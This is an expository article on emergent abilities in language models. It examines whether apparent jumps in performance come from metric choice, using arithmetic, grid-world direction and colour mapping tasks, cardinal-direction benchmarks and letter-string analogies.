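# Reasoning, game playing and domain mapping as emergent abilities of language models, and how to test whether the jumps are real

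## Emergent abilities and the mirage argument

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. It assigns a probability to every token (a word, part of a word, or a digit or two of a number) that could come next in a text. By adding one token after another, it can answer a question, translate a sentence or do a sum. Developers tend to build these models in families, whose members differ in size but share a design and training method. A model's scale is either its number of parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside the network, or its training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) used to train it. For example, OpenAI's GPT-3 family ranged from 125 million to 175 billion parameters.

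Larger language models in the same family predict text better, and the improvement is regular enough to forecast. Prediction is usually measured by cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a long text. Lower loss is better, and it falls along a smooth curve as scale increases. Scores on particular tasks are often less regular. On some tests, small and medium-sized models do no better than guessing, but the largest model in the family gets far more right than guessing could explain. Researchers call a skill that appears this way an emergent ability. The pattern worries people who work on AI safety because a dangerous skill could appear the same way, without any sign of it in smaller models. Since 2023, there has also been a serious argument that much of the suddenness comes from how the tests are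 scored.

### What counted as emergent in 2022

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, gave the definition that later researchers either use or dispute. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. It follows, they wrote, that nobody could have predicted the ability by extending the trend of the smaller models' scores. On a graph, the scores stay flat at chance level and then rise. Chance level is the score expected from guessing, which is 25% on a question with four options and almost zero when the model has to write out a five-digit number.

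Arithmetic supplied the best-known early cases. GPT-3 began to add and subtract three-digit numbers at 13 billion parameters, and four- and five-digit numbers only at 175 billion. Wei and colleagues gathered many other cases from published results on GPT-3, on Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and on DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. Most of the tests used few-shot prompting, which means that the input contains several solved examples before the question and the model gets no further training. Some of the entries concern a technique instead of a task. The main one is chain of thought, where the model writes out intermediate steps before its final answer; Wei and colleagues counted a technique as emergent if it brought no benefit, or did harm, below a certain size. Here is a selection from their list, leaving arithmetic out:

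| Ability | What it involves | Model at which it appeared | Training FLOPs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toxicity classification | Recognising abusive comments | Gopher, 7.1 billion | 1.3 × 10²² |
| Chain of thought, maths word problems | Steps before the answer start to help | LaMDA, 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Chain of thought, StrategyQA | The same, on questions that need several facts | PaLM, 62 billion | 2.9 × 10²³ |
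| Grounded conceptual mappings | Mapping words such as directions onto a small grid written as text | GPT-3, 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| MMLU, average of 57 subjects | Four-option exam questions, from law to mathematics | GPT-3, 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| TruthfulQA | Answering truthfully where a common falsehood tempts | Gopher, 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context | Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM, 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

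Wei's *137 emergent abilities of large language models* later gave a longer list: 67 tasks from BIG-Bench (a crowd-sourced collection of over 200 tests), 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects, seven tasks from individual papers and twelve prompting strategies. It names the model at which each ability appeared. For 48 of the 67 BIG-Bench tasks, the first model above chance was the largest of its family (GPT-3 175B, LaMDA 137B or PaLM 540B). For 44 of the 51 MMLU subjects, it was the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, and the next Chinchilla down has 7 billion parameters. In those cases the jump is a single point on a graph, often for a model much larger than the next one down.

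Wei and colleagues classified 210 BIG-Bench tasks by hand as emergent, smoothly improving, flat or other, then compared the keywords that the tasks' creators had given them. Analogical reasoning was among the five keywords with the highest share of emergent tasks, along with word sense disambiguation, truthfulness, social reasoning and emotional understanding. Arithmetic and mathematics had a rather low share, which the team had not expected. The ranking is rough because most keywords covered fewer than twenty tasks and two of the co-authors had to agree on what "near-random" meant. But it suggests that an explanation built for long sums could miss much of what people have called emergent.

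The definition has weaknesses, some of which Wei and colleagues pointed out themselves. A threshold found in one model family may not hold in another. PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 BIG-Bench tasks where GPT-3 175B and LaMDA 137B did not, although both are larger and took more compute to train. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data and differences in architecture as possible reasons. In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, the philosopher Havlík (2025) makes the more basic objection that the definition only describes the shape of a curve. If developers trained only large models, nobody would see the flat part of the curve, and the same ability would not be called emergent. This is a fair objection to the word, but the narrower dispute over whether the jumps are real is about the shape of the curve.

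### How smooth progress can look like a jump

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, proposed that the models improve gradually and that the researcher's choice of metric bends the gradual improvement into a cliff. The derivation is short. Suppose that the loss per token falls as a power of the number of parameters N:

loss(N) = (N/c)^α, where c is positive and α is negative.

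The exact form does not matter; any smooth decline will do. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the right token, so that probability, p, is

p = exp(−loss),

and it climbs smoothly toward 1 as the model grows. Now let the answer be L tokens long, and let the scorer accept only a perfect answer. This metric is exact match: 1 if the output equals the target, 0 for anything else. If the model gets each token right or wrong independently of the others, its expected score is

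exact match ≈ p^L.

The alternative is to count the mistakes. Token edit distance is the number of tokens that one would have to add, delete or replace to turn the model's answer into the right one. Leaving aside answers that are too long or too short, its expected value is

edit distance ≈ L(1 − p).

Take the sum 4,821 + 6,432, with one token per digit. The answer is 11,253. A model that writes 11,353 has one digit wrong, and a model that writes 70,986 has all five wrong. Exact match is 0 for both. The edit distances are 1 and 5. Exact match is an all-or-nothing metric and edit distance a graded one, and for answers of five tokens they part company like this:

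| Probability p of getting one token right | Exact match, p^5 | Expected wrong tokens, 5(1 − p) | Correct answers to expect in 100 questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 0.24% | 3.5 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 3.1% | 2.5 | 3 |
| 0.7 | 16.8% | 1.5 | 17 |
| 0.9 | 59.0% | 0.5 | 59 |

Each step down the table adds 0.2 to p and removes one wrong token, but exact match rises by 3 percentage points, then 14, then 42.

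The top row shows a second problem. A model with p = 0.3 gets about one answer in 410 completely right. On a test of 100 questions, the probability that it gets none right is (1 − 0.00243)^100, or about 78%. The graph will most likely show zero, and the reader will conclude that the model cannot add, even though it does much better than a model that picks digits at random. Schaeffer and colleagues describe this as a lack of resolution, because a test with 100 questions cannot register a difference smaller than one part in 100.

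The choice of model sizes can also make smooth improvement look like a jump. Suppose that each tenfold growth in parameters halves the loss per token, from 1.2 to 0.6 to 0.3 to 0.15. Exact-match accuracy on five tokens then rises from 0.25% to 5% to 22% to 47%. Someone who tests only the smallest and largest of these models sees accuracy go from almost zero to nearly half, even though p^5 is a smooth function with no threshold. The apparent threshold comes from the nonlinear metric, too few questions to catch the small models' rare successes, and too few model sizes to show the gradual rise. An apparent jump of this kind, with outputs that improve smoothly underneath, is a mirage effect. A real discontinuity would remain under graded metrics, with enough questions, closely spaced model sizes and repeated training runs.

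The argument takes a different form for multiple-choice tests, where the model doesn't have to get a long string right. The usual metric, multiple-choice grade, is 1 if the model puts its highest probability on the correct option and 0 otherwise. With two options, a model that moves from 0.49 to 0.51 on the correct one goes from 0 to 1, while a model that moves from 0.10 to 0.49 stays at 0. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, describes the general case, in which a hidden score grows with the logarithm of scale and the benchmark records only whether that score has passed a threshold. The recorded result jumps from 0 to 1 even though the hidden score rises continuously. On a test with many questions, the average should rise more gradually, because different questions can cross their thresholds at different model sizes. A steep rise in the average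 requires many questions to cross at about the same size, so the threshold argument explains a sudden jump on a test with thousands of questions less easily than a jump on a single question, which it explains very well.

The graded counterpart here is the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probability the model gave each option and the correct value, 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. Lower scores are better. On a four-option question, a model that puts all its probability on one option picked at random averages 1.5, while a model that gives every option 25% scores 0.75, even though both have an accuracy of 25%, no better than chance. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) made this point against the mirage argument in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. A Brier score that falls toward 0.75 may only mean that the model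 no longer gives wrong answers high probability.

The derivation assumes that tokens are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is false, and that the error rate is constant along the answer, which is also false. If mistakes come in clumps, a model will get whole answers right more often than p^L implies, which makes the bend less sharp but doesn't remove it. The assumption that p rises smoothly on the task in question matters more. Scaling laws describe the loss on text in general, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, explains why a smooth fall in that loss doesn't guarantee a smooth rise in p on a particular task. If a model learns many separate skills, each abruptly but at different moments, the average over all of them can still fall smoothly. Researchers therefore have to measure whether p climbs gradually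 on four-digit addition or on analogies.

### What Schaeffer and colleagues measured

Schaeffer and colleagues began with arithmetic because OpenAI let outsiders query GPT-3, so they could collect new outputs. They tested models with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters on multiplying two two-digit numbers and adding two four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in each prompt. The familiar jump appeared when they scored answers of four or five digits by exact match. When they scored the same outputs by token edit distance, performance improved steadily with model size instead. They then returned to exact match with more questions, and every model, including the smallest, scored above chance. As answers got longer, exact match fell roughly geometrically and edit distance rose roughly in proportion to length, as p^L and L(1 − p) predict.

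The re-scoring isolates the effect of the metric, because nothing else changed. But it has only four data points, with none between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, and four points can look smooth whatever happens in that 26-fold gap. The finding from the extra questions is stronger because it does not depend on interpolating between models. The small models were not performing at chance, so on these two tasks the ability did not meet the definition of emergence.

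For other model families, they had to work from published results. Of the 39 preferred metrics in BIG-Bench, at most 5 showed any possible emergence. They measured this with an index that divides the difference between the best and worst scores by the typical step between neighbouring model sizes (the square root of the median squared step). The index is negative if the larger model has the worst score. A family that improves by 0.01 four times and then by 0.5 gets 54, while one that improves by the same total in five equal steps gets 5. Because a high value only hints at emergence, they repeated the analysis with Wei's hand-made annotations. Emergent cases then appeared under 4 of the 39 metrics, and two of those, multiple-choice grade and exact string match, accounted for more than 92% of them.

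The strength of the 92% figure as evidence depends on how often BIG-Bench uses those two metrics. If most tasks were scored with only one or the other, most emergent cases would appear under them whatever the cause. Schaeffer and colleagues partly answer this by noting that BIG-Bench often scores one task under several metrics, and the jumps did not appear under the others. But this argument is about many tasks taken together, and it cannot replace scoring the same outputs from a single task under two different metrics.

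"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also re-scored outputs from the LaMDA family, which BIG-Bench makes available. It took tasks on which LaMDA jumped under multiple-choice grade and scored them again with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared. Outside arithmetic, these are the only language tasks it re-scored. It did not re-score GPT-3's results on the grid-world mappings or on MMLU, Gopher's on TruthfulQA, PaLM's on Word in Context, or any of the chain-of-thought results. Some of these results could not be re-scored because several of the models were private.

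In their last experiments, they tried to create jumps in computer vision, where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks of different sizes to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly with size. Then they defined a new metric, the share of images with an error below a fixed cutoff. For some cutoffs, the same networks seemed to suddenly gain the ability to reconstruct images as size increased. They got a similar effect with transformers (the type of network behind language models) that classified handwritten characters, by giving credit only if the network labelled every image in a sequence correctly. They got it again with a simpler network on handwritten digits. These results show that a metric can make smooth progress look like a jump in very different kinds of network, but they cannot settle whether that happened in a given language task.

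In the paper's limitations section, Schaeffer and colleagues write that they are not denying that language models can have emergent abilities, and that their claim covers only some of the reported cases. Even so, people have often remembered the paper as a claim that emergence does not exist. Schaeffer and colleagues had made a stronger claim in their May 2023 preprint, where they called metric choice "likely wholly responsible for emergent abilities". In the conference version, they changed this to "possibly responsible for some claimed emergent abilities". Public accounts followed the stronger version. Stanford HAI's *AI’s Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023) quoted Schaeffer as saying that if artificial general intelligence emerges, "we should be able to see it coming", which goes well beyond what two arithmetic tasks and a set of LaMDA scores can support. The paper won an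 outstanding paper award at NeurIPS 2023, a leading machine-learning conference, according to AIhub's *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage?* (2024).

### The dispute over partial credit

Wei and colleagues had themselves raised the concern about metrics in 2022, before the mirage paper. They warned that scoring long answers by exact match could make a series of small improvements look like emergence. They ran two checks, and the results supported different conclusions.

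The first was to plot cross-entropy loss for six BIG-Bench tasks on which LaMDA's score jumps. On all six, the loss was already improving at model sizes where the ordinary score was still at chance. This is expected if the mirage argument is right, at least for the three tasks where the model writes out its answer (on the three classification tasks, the log-probabilities of right and wrong answers make the result harder to interpret). But on the written-answer tasks, the slope of the loss curve also changed visibly at about the size where the ordinary score began to rise sharply.

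In a second check, reported in their Appendix A.2, Wei and colleagues scored three emergent tasks with written answers under every metric that BIG-Bench provides, including BLEU, ROUGE and BLEURT, which give partial credit. BLEU and ROUGE measure the overlap in words between the model's answer and reference answers, while BLEURT uses a separate model trained to rate similarity. Scores on all three tasks still jumped under every metric, and Wei and colleagues concluded that exact-match scoring did not fully explain the jumps.

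Schaeffer and colleagues have a good reply to part of this, which is that a metric can give partial credit and still be sharp. ROUGE-L-Sum, the version of ROUGE in BIG-Bench, finds the longest sequence of words that the answer shares, in order, with each reference, and combines the matches across references. A model with few errors benefits disproportionately, because a mismatch with one reference can be a match with another. In their simulations, the score dropped steeply when the error rate per token rose from only 0.05 to 0.1. BLEU has a similar defect. It takes the geometric mean of the shares of matching single words, pairs, triples and runs of four, so one share of zero makes the whole score zero. Under the earlier independence assumption, those shares are roughly p, p², p³ and p⁴, and their geometric mean is p^2.5, which is a gentler curve than p^5 but still far from a straight line.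 A model with p = 0.3 then scores about 5%, and one with p = 0.9 about 77%.

So two of the three partial-credit metrics cannot support the conclusion that Wei and colleagues draw from them. The reply does not cover BLEURT, for which Schaeffer and colleagues ran no simulation, or explain the elbow in the loss. An edit distance on the same LaMDA outputs would be a better test for these three tasks than any of the metrics in the appendix.

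In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* (2023), Wei raised a different kind of objection to the mirage paper, arguing that exact match measures what people want from arithmetic, even if it is harsh. Someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 doesn't help them, and any rule for giving it partial credit would be arbitrary. Wei granted that a smooth metric would be very valuable if it could be used to predict exact-match scores, but had seen no substantial evidence that anyone could make such predictions. Smooth improvement on some tasks also doesn't show that the rest improve smoothly. On one of the six LaMDA tasks, writing out words from the International Phonetic Alphabet, the loss itself has a large kink.

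The two sides are partly addressing different questions. Wei cares about whether a useful score rises suddenly without warning, while Schaeffer and colleagues care about whether the model's outputs change abruptly. With p = 0.3 and five-token answers, they can both be right, because scores on a 100-question test would give no warning even though the model is improving steadily. They do disagree about cases where a graded metric also has a kink, and the evidence on those cases has since moved somewhat toward Wei's view. Du and colleagues found that the turning point on two large exams was still there when they switched to graded metrics. As of late 2026, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, metric choice explains some of the reported cases but not others.

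No general verdict therefore covers the grid worlds, the analogies and the board games, and each claim has to be judged on its own measurements. What matters most is how the researchers scored the answers, how many questions they asked and which model sizes they tested. An all-or-nothing metric on a long answer bends the curve by a known amount, and re-scoring the same outputs can undo this. One of the emergent tasks on the 2022 list, a test of logical arguments, has only 32 questions, so a single lucky answer raises the score by about three percentage points. The range of model sizes also varies. LaMDA came in thirteen sizes and PaLM in three, and Gopher has no model between 7.1 billion and 280 billion parameters.

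## Mapping words onto a small world: directions and colours

The 2022 list of emergent abilities includes "grounded conceptual mappings", an entry that rests on a single experiment. In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, Patel and Pavlick (2022) asked whether a model that has only read text can connect a word such as "north" or "red" to something outside language, a connection usually called grounding. A model can learn from text alone that north and south are opposites, but not which way to walk. Patel and Pavlick wrote out tiny worlds as text, labelled parts of them for the model, and checked whether it could label the rest.

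### Grids, colour codes and scrambled worlds

In the direction tasks, a world is a grid of zeros with a single 1 in it, and the position of the 1 determines the label. One version uses the eight compass directions, and the other uses six spatial terms (left, right, up, down, top and bottom). The grids have between one and eight rows and columns. A compass prompt, cut down to two solved examples, looks like this:

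```
World:
[0. 1. 0.]
[0. 0. 0.]
Answer: north

World:
[0. 0. 0.]
[0. 0. 0.]
[1. 0. 0.]
Answer: southwest

World:
[0. 0. 0. 0.]
[0. 0. 0. 1.]
[0. 0. 0. 0.]
Answer:
```

The right continuation is "east". The real prompts contained 20 solved examples. In the colour task, the world is an RGB code, which gives the amounts of red, green and blue as three numbers, and the label is one of 367 colour names. For example, the code (255, 0, 0) goes with "red".

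Patel and Pavlick ran two kinds of test. In the unseen-worlds test, the examples cover all the labels, and the model has to apply one to a new grid. Colours have no such test, because each colour has only one code. In the harder unseen-concepts test, the examples might cover only north, east and northeast, and the model then has to label a grid whose answer is south or west. For colours, the examples cover the six primary and secondary colours and 57 others from one region, such as the shades of red, and the model is then tested on colours from other regions.

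A model might pass from memory, since the web has many tables that pair colour codes with names. To control for this, Patel and Pavlick built rotated worlds, where every label moves but the relations between labels stay the same. If the compass turns 90 degrees, "north" is at the right-hand edge of the grid and "south" at the left. They rotated the colours in the three-dimensional space of RGB codes, and for spatial terms they swapped the members of each pair. They also built random worlds by scrambling the labels, which destroys the relations. A model that relies on memory should do well only in the true world, while one that maps one structure onto another should do equally well in the true and rotated worlds and badly in the random one.

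### What the five models scored

The models were four sizes of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 family, and the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Each wrote up to five tokens. The main score, Top-1 accuracy, counts an answer as right if it contains the correct label or part of it, so "red" earns full marks for "deep tuscan red" while "wine" earns nothing. An appendix repeats the scoring by exact match. The results for spatial terms in unseen worlds were:

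| Model | Top-1, true world | Top-1, rotated | Top-1, random | Exact match, true world | Exact match, random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, 124 million | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| GPT-2, 355 million | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| GPT-2, 774 million | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.16 | 0.39 | 0.13 |

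Guessing among the six words would score 0.16. The four GPT-2 models score lower because they often write something that isn't a direction, such as "the" or "world". GPT-3 scores nearly three times the guessing rate. The results are similar for the eight compass directions, where guessing would score 0.13. The GPT-2 models score between 0.10 and 0.13, and GPT-3 scores 0.43.

Rotating the world does not lower GPT-3's performance, but randomising it reduces performance to chance. *Representation in large language models* (2025) takes the equivalent result for colours as evidence against a look-up table, which would have no entries for the newly rotated codes. That seems right. GPT-3 also had not memorised much of the table, since without examples it could name the colour for an RGB code only 7.3% of the time.

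On the stricter exact-match score, the small models improve steadily, from 0.02 to 0.10, while the more lenient score stays flat. The same rise appears in the random world, where there is no structure to map, so it isn't evidence of hidden progress at mapping. The larger GPT-2 models were evidently learning to reply with a bare direction word, but got no better at choosing the right one. Scores in the true and random worlds don't diverge until GPT-3.

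On unseen concepts, GPT-3 scored 0.28 for spatial terms, 0.30 for compass directions and 0.23 for colours. The 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 scored 0.14, 0.13 and 0.10. In their text, Patel and Pavlick report that GPT-3 scored over 40% on colours, but that figure matches an easier version of the test, in which the held-out colours come from all over the spectrum. Rotation again made little difference, while GPT-3's scores fell to between 0.08 and 0.13 with random labels.

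These scores are less impressive than the first set. In the example with three labels shown, guessing among the other five would score 0.20, so 0.30 is only modestly better. Under exact match, GPT-3's direction scores fall to 0.09 and 0.10, below plain guessing, presumably because it wrote other words around the right one. When the prompt showed only north, south, east and west, GPT-3 did not extend the mapping to the diagonals, scoring 0.12 on them and 0.10 with scrambled labels.

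The paper also reports a Top-3 score, which gives credit if any of three answers is right. GPT-3 scored 0.76 on spatial terms in unseen worlds, which the paper compares with the same 0.16 baseline. Three different random guesses among six words would succeed half the time, so the real margin over chance is much smaller.

The colour results don't fit the pattern of an emergent ability very well, because they have no flat stretch at chance level before the rise. Exact-match scores on unseen colours are 0.02, 0.03, 0.07, 0.09 and 0.19 from the smallest model to the largest, while guessing among 367 names would score about 0.003. Some of the rise must again come from learning what kind of answer to give, since the two largest models still score 0.05 and 0.08 in the random world.

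### Could the jump on directions be a mirage?

Two of the usual causes of a mirage are weak here. The answers are only a word long, so errors compound much less under exact match than they do on five-digit sums. Patel and Pavlick also had 672 grids to draw on. If most of them served as test questions, a score near 0.10 has a standard error of only one or two percentage points.

The scoring is also less all-or-nothing than ordinary multiple-choice grading. The models drew their answers at random, in proportion to the probabilities they assigned, after dropping the least likely words. A model that gives "left" a 30% probability should write it roughly 30% of the time, while multiple-choice grading might score it 0 on every question. But Top-1 accuracy uses only the most probable of three such samples, which makes it somewhat more all-or-nothing, and a right answer among the dropped words never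 appears, so a graded score could still reveal something that Top-1 accuracy misses.

Patel and Pavlick supply a graded score for colours, called grounding distance. It is the straight-line distance in RGB space between the colour the model named and the colour it should have named. For dark red, the answer "wine" gives a distance of 76.5 and "light crimson" gives 208.1. The averages for the five models, from smallest to largest, are 328.3, 309.5, 209.6, 190.7 and 96.3. Lower is better, so the score improves at every step, including those where direction accuracy stays flat. At first sight, this is what the mirage argument predicts.

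The catch is in Appendix C of the paper. A word like "the" has no position in colour space, so Patel and Pavlick gave every answer that was not a colour a fixed distance of 500, more than any two colours can be apart. The average therefore mixes two quantities:

average distance = q·d + (1 − q)·500

where q is the share of answers that name some colour and d is the average distance among those answers. The score can fall because the model names colours more often or because it names nearer ones. Only a fall in d would be progress at mapping.

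There is enough information to roughly separate the two for the smallest and largest models. Patel and Pavlick report that 53% of the smallest model's answers and 98% of GPT-3's were on topic. If those rates hold for colours, d is about 176 for the smallest model and 88 for GPT-3. Picking colour names at random gives 174.9, so the smallest model did no better than chance when it named a colour.

They give no on-topic rates for the three models in between, but we can estimate them from the formula. If a model's colour names are no better than random, d is 174.9, and we can solve for the share of on-topic answers that would produce its reported average.

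| Model | Reported average distance | On-topic share needed if its colours were random |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, 124 million | 328.3 | 53% |
| GPT-2, 355 million | 309.5 | 59% |
| GPT-2, 774 million | 209.6 | 89% |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion | 190.7 | 95% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 96.3 | Over 100%, so impossible |

The whole improvement across GPT-2, from 328.3 to 190.7, could come from models learning to answer with a colour without learning which colour is correct. The published averages are also consistent with real progress at choosing colours. If the 1.5-billion-parameter model answered with a colour only 80% of the time, its colours were about 113 away from the correct ones on average. Learning to answer with a colour can't fully explain GPT-3's average, which is below the 174.9 that random colours would score even if every answer were a colour.

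The paper's baseline of 334.9 for guessing any word from the vocabulary doesn't fit this account. Such a guesser would hardly ever name a colour and should average close to 500, so either the baseline or the penalty must differ from the description. If the penalty were about 335, the smallest model's colours would be some 322 away on average, far worse than random. A penalty of 500 therefore seems more likely, but the decomposition depends on that assumption.

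Anyone with the saved answers could settle the matter without a new experiment by reporting q for each model and then averaging the distance over colour answers alone. It would be fairer to use only the questions on which every model named a colour, since a small model may do so mainly on the easy ones. RGB distance is also a crude measure, because equal steps in it don't look equally large to a person. Patel and Pavlick took their colour data from Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues' *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, which used CIELAB, a colour space built so that distances match perceived differences.

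### A gap of 117 times

GPT-3 has 117 times as many parameters as the largest GPT-2 model, with no model tested in between. Direction accuracy could have risen gradually across that gap or jumped somewhere inside it, and the graph would look the same. Exact match on unseen colours rises by about 0.065 for each tenfold increase in size from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and by about 0.05 per tenfold increase across the gap. The last step for colours looks big on the graph because it spans a larger increase in size.

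The gap also separates two model families. GPT-3 learned from a different and much larger body of text than GPT-2, so more than size changes at the last point. Wei and colleagues obscure this when they write that performance rises above chance only with "the largest GPT-3 model", which suggests that smaller GPT-3 models had failed, when Patel and Pavlick didn't test any. OpenAI had trained seven, from 125 million to 13 billion parameters. The 1.3-billion-parameter model would have been especially useful because it is almost the size of the largest GPT-2. If it had also scored about 0.10, the difference between the families would have mattered little.

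Schaeffer and colleagues could have filled part of the gap with the four GPT-3 sizes they queried for arithmetic. Their mirage paper prints the direction curve beside the jump they had induced in a classifier of handwritten digits, but doesn't re-score the direction task. The two curves look alike, but this can't show what produced the direction curve.

### The test nobody seems to have run

The missing experiment is easy to describe. Take one model family with many sizes, closely spaced between about 1 and 100 billion parameters, and give every model the same grids. Instead of sampling an answer, read off the probability of each of the eight direction labels, multiplying token probabilities where a label such as "northeast" takes more than one token. The probability of the right label then splits into two factors:

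p(right label) = q × r

Here q is the total probability on all eight labels, and r is the right label's share of that total. Taking negative logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the loss has one part for staying on topic and one for choosing the direction. Suppose q rises from 0.5 to 0.95 while r stays at one in eight. The loss falls from 2.77 to 2.13, even though the model is still no better than chance at choosing among the eight directions. For the jump in accuracy to be a mirage, r itself would have to rise smoothly across the model sizes at which accuracy stays at chance.

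Angular error would measure how far off each answer is, which r leaves out. If the answer is north, northeast is 45 degrees off and south is 180. Random guessing among the eight directions gives an average error of 90 degrees. A model that has learned the north–south axis but not which end is which also averages 90, because it is off by 0 degrees half the time and 180 the other half, even though its accuracy is 50%. The full spread of errors is therefore more informative than the mean. The rotated and random worlds should stay in the design, because a rise that also appears with scrambled labels does not come from mapping.

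No one appears to have published a re-run of Patel and Pavlick's task along these lines. The closest experiment is in *From Text to Space* (2025), where Martorell had Meta's Llama 3 models steer an agent toward a goal on a five-by-five grid by choosing up, down, left or right. He tested six model sizes between 1 and 90 billion parameters, using six text formats to describe the grid and 100 trials for each combination. Success rose with size, from around 10% for most formats at 1 and 3 billion parameters, the same as random moves, to at least 74% at 70 and 90 billion.

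Martorell also used two graded scores: the efficiency of successful routes, and how much closer the agent got to the goal on failed trials. On failed trials, the 1- and 3-billion-parameter models got no closer. The 8- and 11-billion-parameter models got closer only when the prompt gave positions as coordinates, and even that result was borderline (p = 0.053). The 70- and 90-billion-parameter models got closer in every format. The smallest models therefore show no gradual improvement on this score, which is weak evidence against a mirage because failed trials leave out each model's best work. The comparison also covers only four distinct sizes for text, with a wide gap between 8 and 70 billion parameters, because Meta made the 11- and 90-billion-parameter models by adding image processing to the 8- and 70-billion ones.

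His comparison of formats is more informative. The 8-billion-parameter model reached the goal in 66% of trials when given coordinates, but in only 30% with its next-best format, a grid drawn in symbols. Even the smallest models beat chance when the coordinates were written in JSON, a standard data format, but not when they were written in chess notation. The model size at which the skill seems to appear therefore depends on how the researcher writes down the world. Patel and Pavlick drew their direction worlds as grids of characters, the kind of format Martorell's mid-sized models struggled with.

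### Later tests of direction

Most later work tests how well models handle directions but gives little evidence on how the skill grows with model size. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) used a control similar to Patel and Pavlick's rotated worlds in *Reasoning or Reciting?*. They asked GPT-4 and three other models for the coordinates of objects placed by compass directions, both on an ordinary map and on maps with swapped, rotated or scrambled axes. A separate question checked whether the model had understood the new map. Across the paper's 11 tasks, including this one, the models usually stayed above chance under altered rules but did clearly worse than under the familiar ones.

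GPT-3's accuracy had not dropped under rotation. One likely reason for the difference is that Patel and Pavlick gave the model 20 or more solved examples of the new layout, while Wu and colleagues described it without examples. GPT-3 also got only 45% on the familiar version, so it probably relied less on habits that rotation would disrupt.

*Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Reason about Cardinal Directions* (Cohn and Blackwell, 2024) tests eight models on 5,760 questions, generated from six templates by varying the directions, pronouns and ways of travelling. In a typical question, someone is walking south along the east shore of a lake, and the model must say which direction the lake is in (west). The best model, a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, got 59.5% right. In a follow-up, Cohn and Blackwell (2025) tested 28 models. OpenAI's o1 scored highest, with 92%, and OLMo 2, a small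 open model, scored lowest, with 16%.

Cohn and Blackwell compare these scores with 12.5%, the rate for guessing among eight directions, but other forms of guessing do much better. The lake has to be on one side of the walker or the other, so someone who knew only that would be right half the time. Someone who always named the direction opposite to the shore in the question would be right on four of the six templates, or 67%. The two exceptions are about islands, where the sea lies on the same side as the shore. Compared with 67%, a score of 59.5% is poor, but o1's 92% clearly reflects more than guessing.

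The 2025 study cannot show whether the skill emerges, because it mixes many families, mostly commercial models of undisclosed size, and its main score is accuracy alone. But its breakdown of the errors shows what measuring angular error could add. The most common mistake was 90 degrees off for 11 models and 180 degrees off for five. GPT-4.5 answered every question correctly on five templates but got every question wrong on the sixth, which concerns a road. 91% of those wrong answers were 90 degrees off, pointing along the road. Cohn and Blackwell suspect that their questions were in its training data.

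Pan, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?*, gave models text descriptions of simulated homes and found that individual models were much worse at working out directions from a new viewpoint than at recalling where things were. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for example, scored about 89% on recall and 23% on directions in English. Models with 27 and 32 billion parameters had the same weakness as smaller ones. The viewpoint questions had all-or-nothing scoring. On a different task, writing out a full map of objects and their containers, Pan and colleagues also gave partial credit, which changed the models' ranking considerably.

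*Can Small Language Models Be Fine-Tuned to Reliably Reason about Cardinal Directions?* (Andreakis, Blackwell and colleagues, 2026) shows most clearly what small models do when they fail. The researchers gave Cohn and Blackwell's 5,760 questions to a version of Google's Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters. It got 4.4% right, well below the guessing rate. In 72% of its wrong answers, it repeated a direction from the question, usually the first one. Sixteen solved examples in the prompt raised the score to 11%, and 400 examples raised it to 20%. Further training on about four fifths of the questions raised it to 100% on the whole set. A model of this size therefore has enough capacity for everything the benchmark demands, and its failure with prompts alone is little evidence that it is too small for the task.

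Andreakis and colleagues then trained the same model on only the plainest lake questions. It answered the other lake, park and road questions almost perfectly but got 0% on the islands, which is worse than guessing. A graph of accuracy would not show that the model named the exact opposite of the right direction every time, which it could only do by following the layout of the scene and applying the lake rule to the sea.

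## Analogies between domains

In the grid tasks, a model saw 20 or more solved examples before it had to label a new world. An analogy problem usually gives only one, and the solver has to find the relation in that example and apply it to a second case made of different things. When Wei and colleagues sorted BIG-Bench by keyword, analogical reasoning had one of the highest shares of emergent tasks.

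The simplest problems use strings of letters. If a b c d changes to a b c e, what should i j k l change to? Most people answer i j k m. They compare the first two strings, see that only the last letter differs, and look for a description of the change. They could describe it as replacing the last letter with e or with the next letter of the alphabet. The second description carries over more naturally to a string ending in l. The first gives i j k e, which is defensible but less common. Harder problems alter the form of the second string. In i i j j k k l l, for example, "last letter" has to become "last pair", and the answer is i i j j k k m m. Researchers call such a change a generalization, and one problem can combine up to three.
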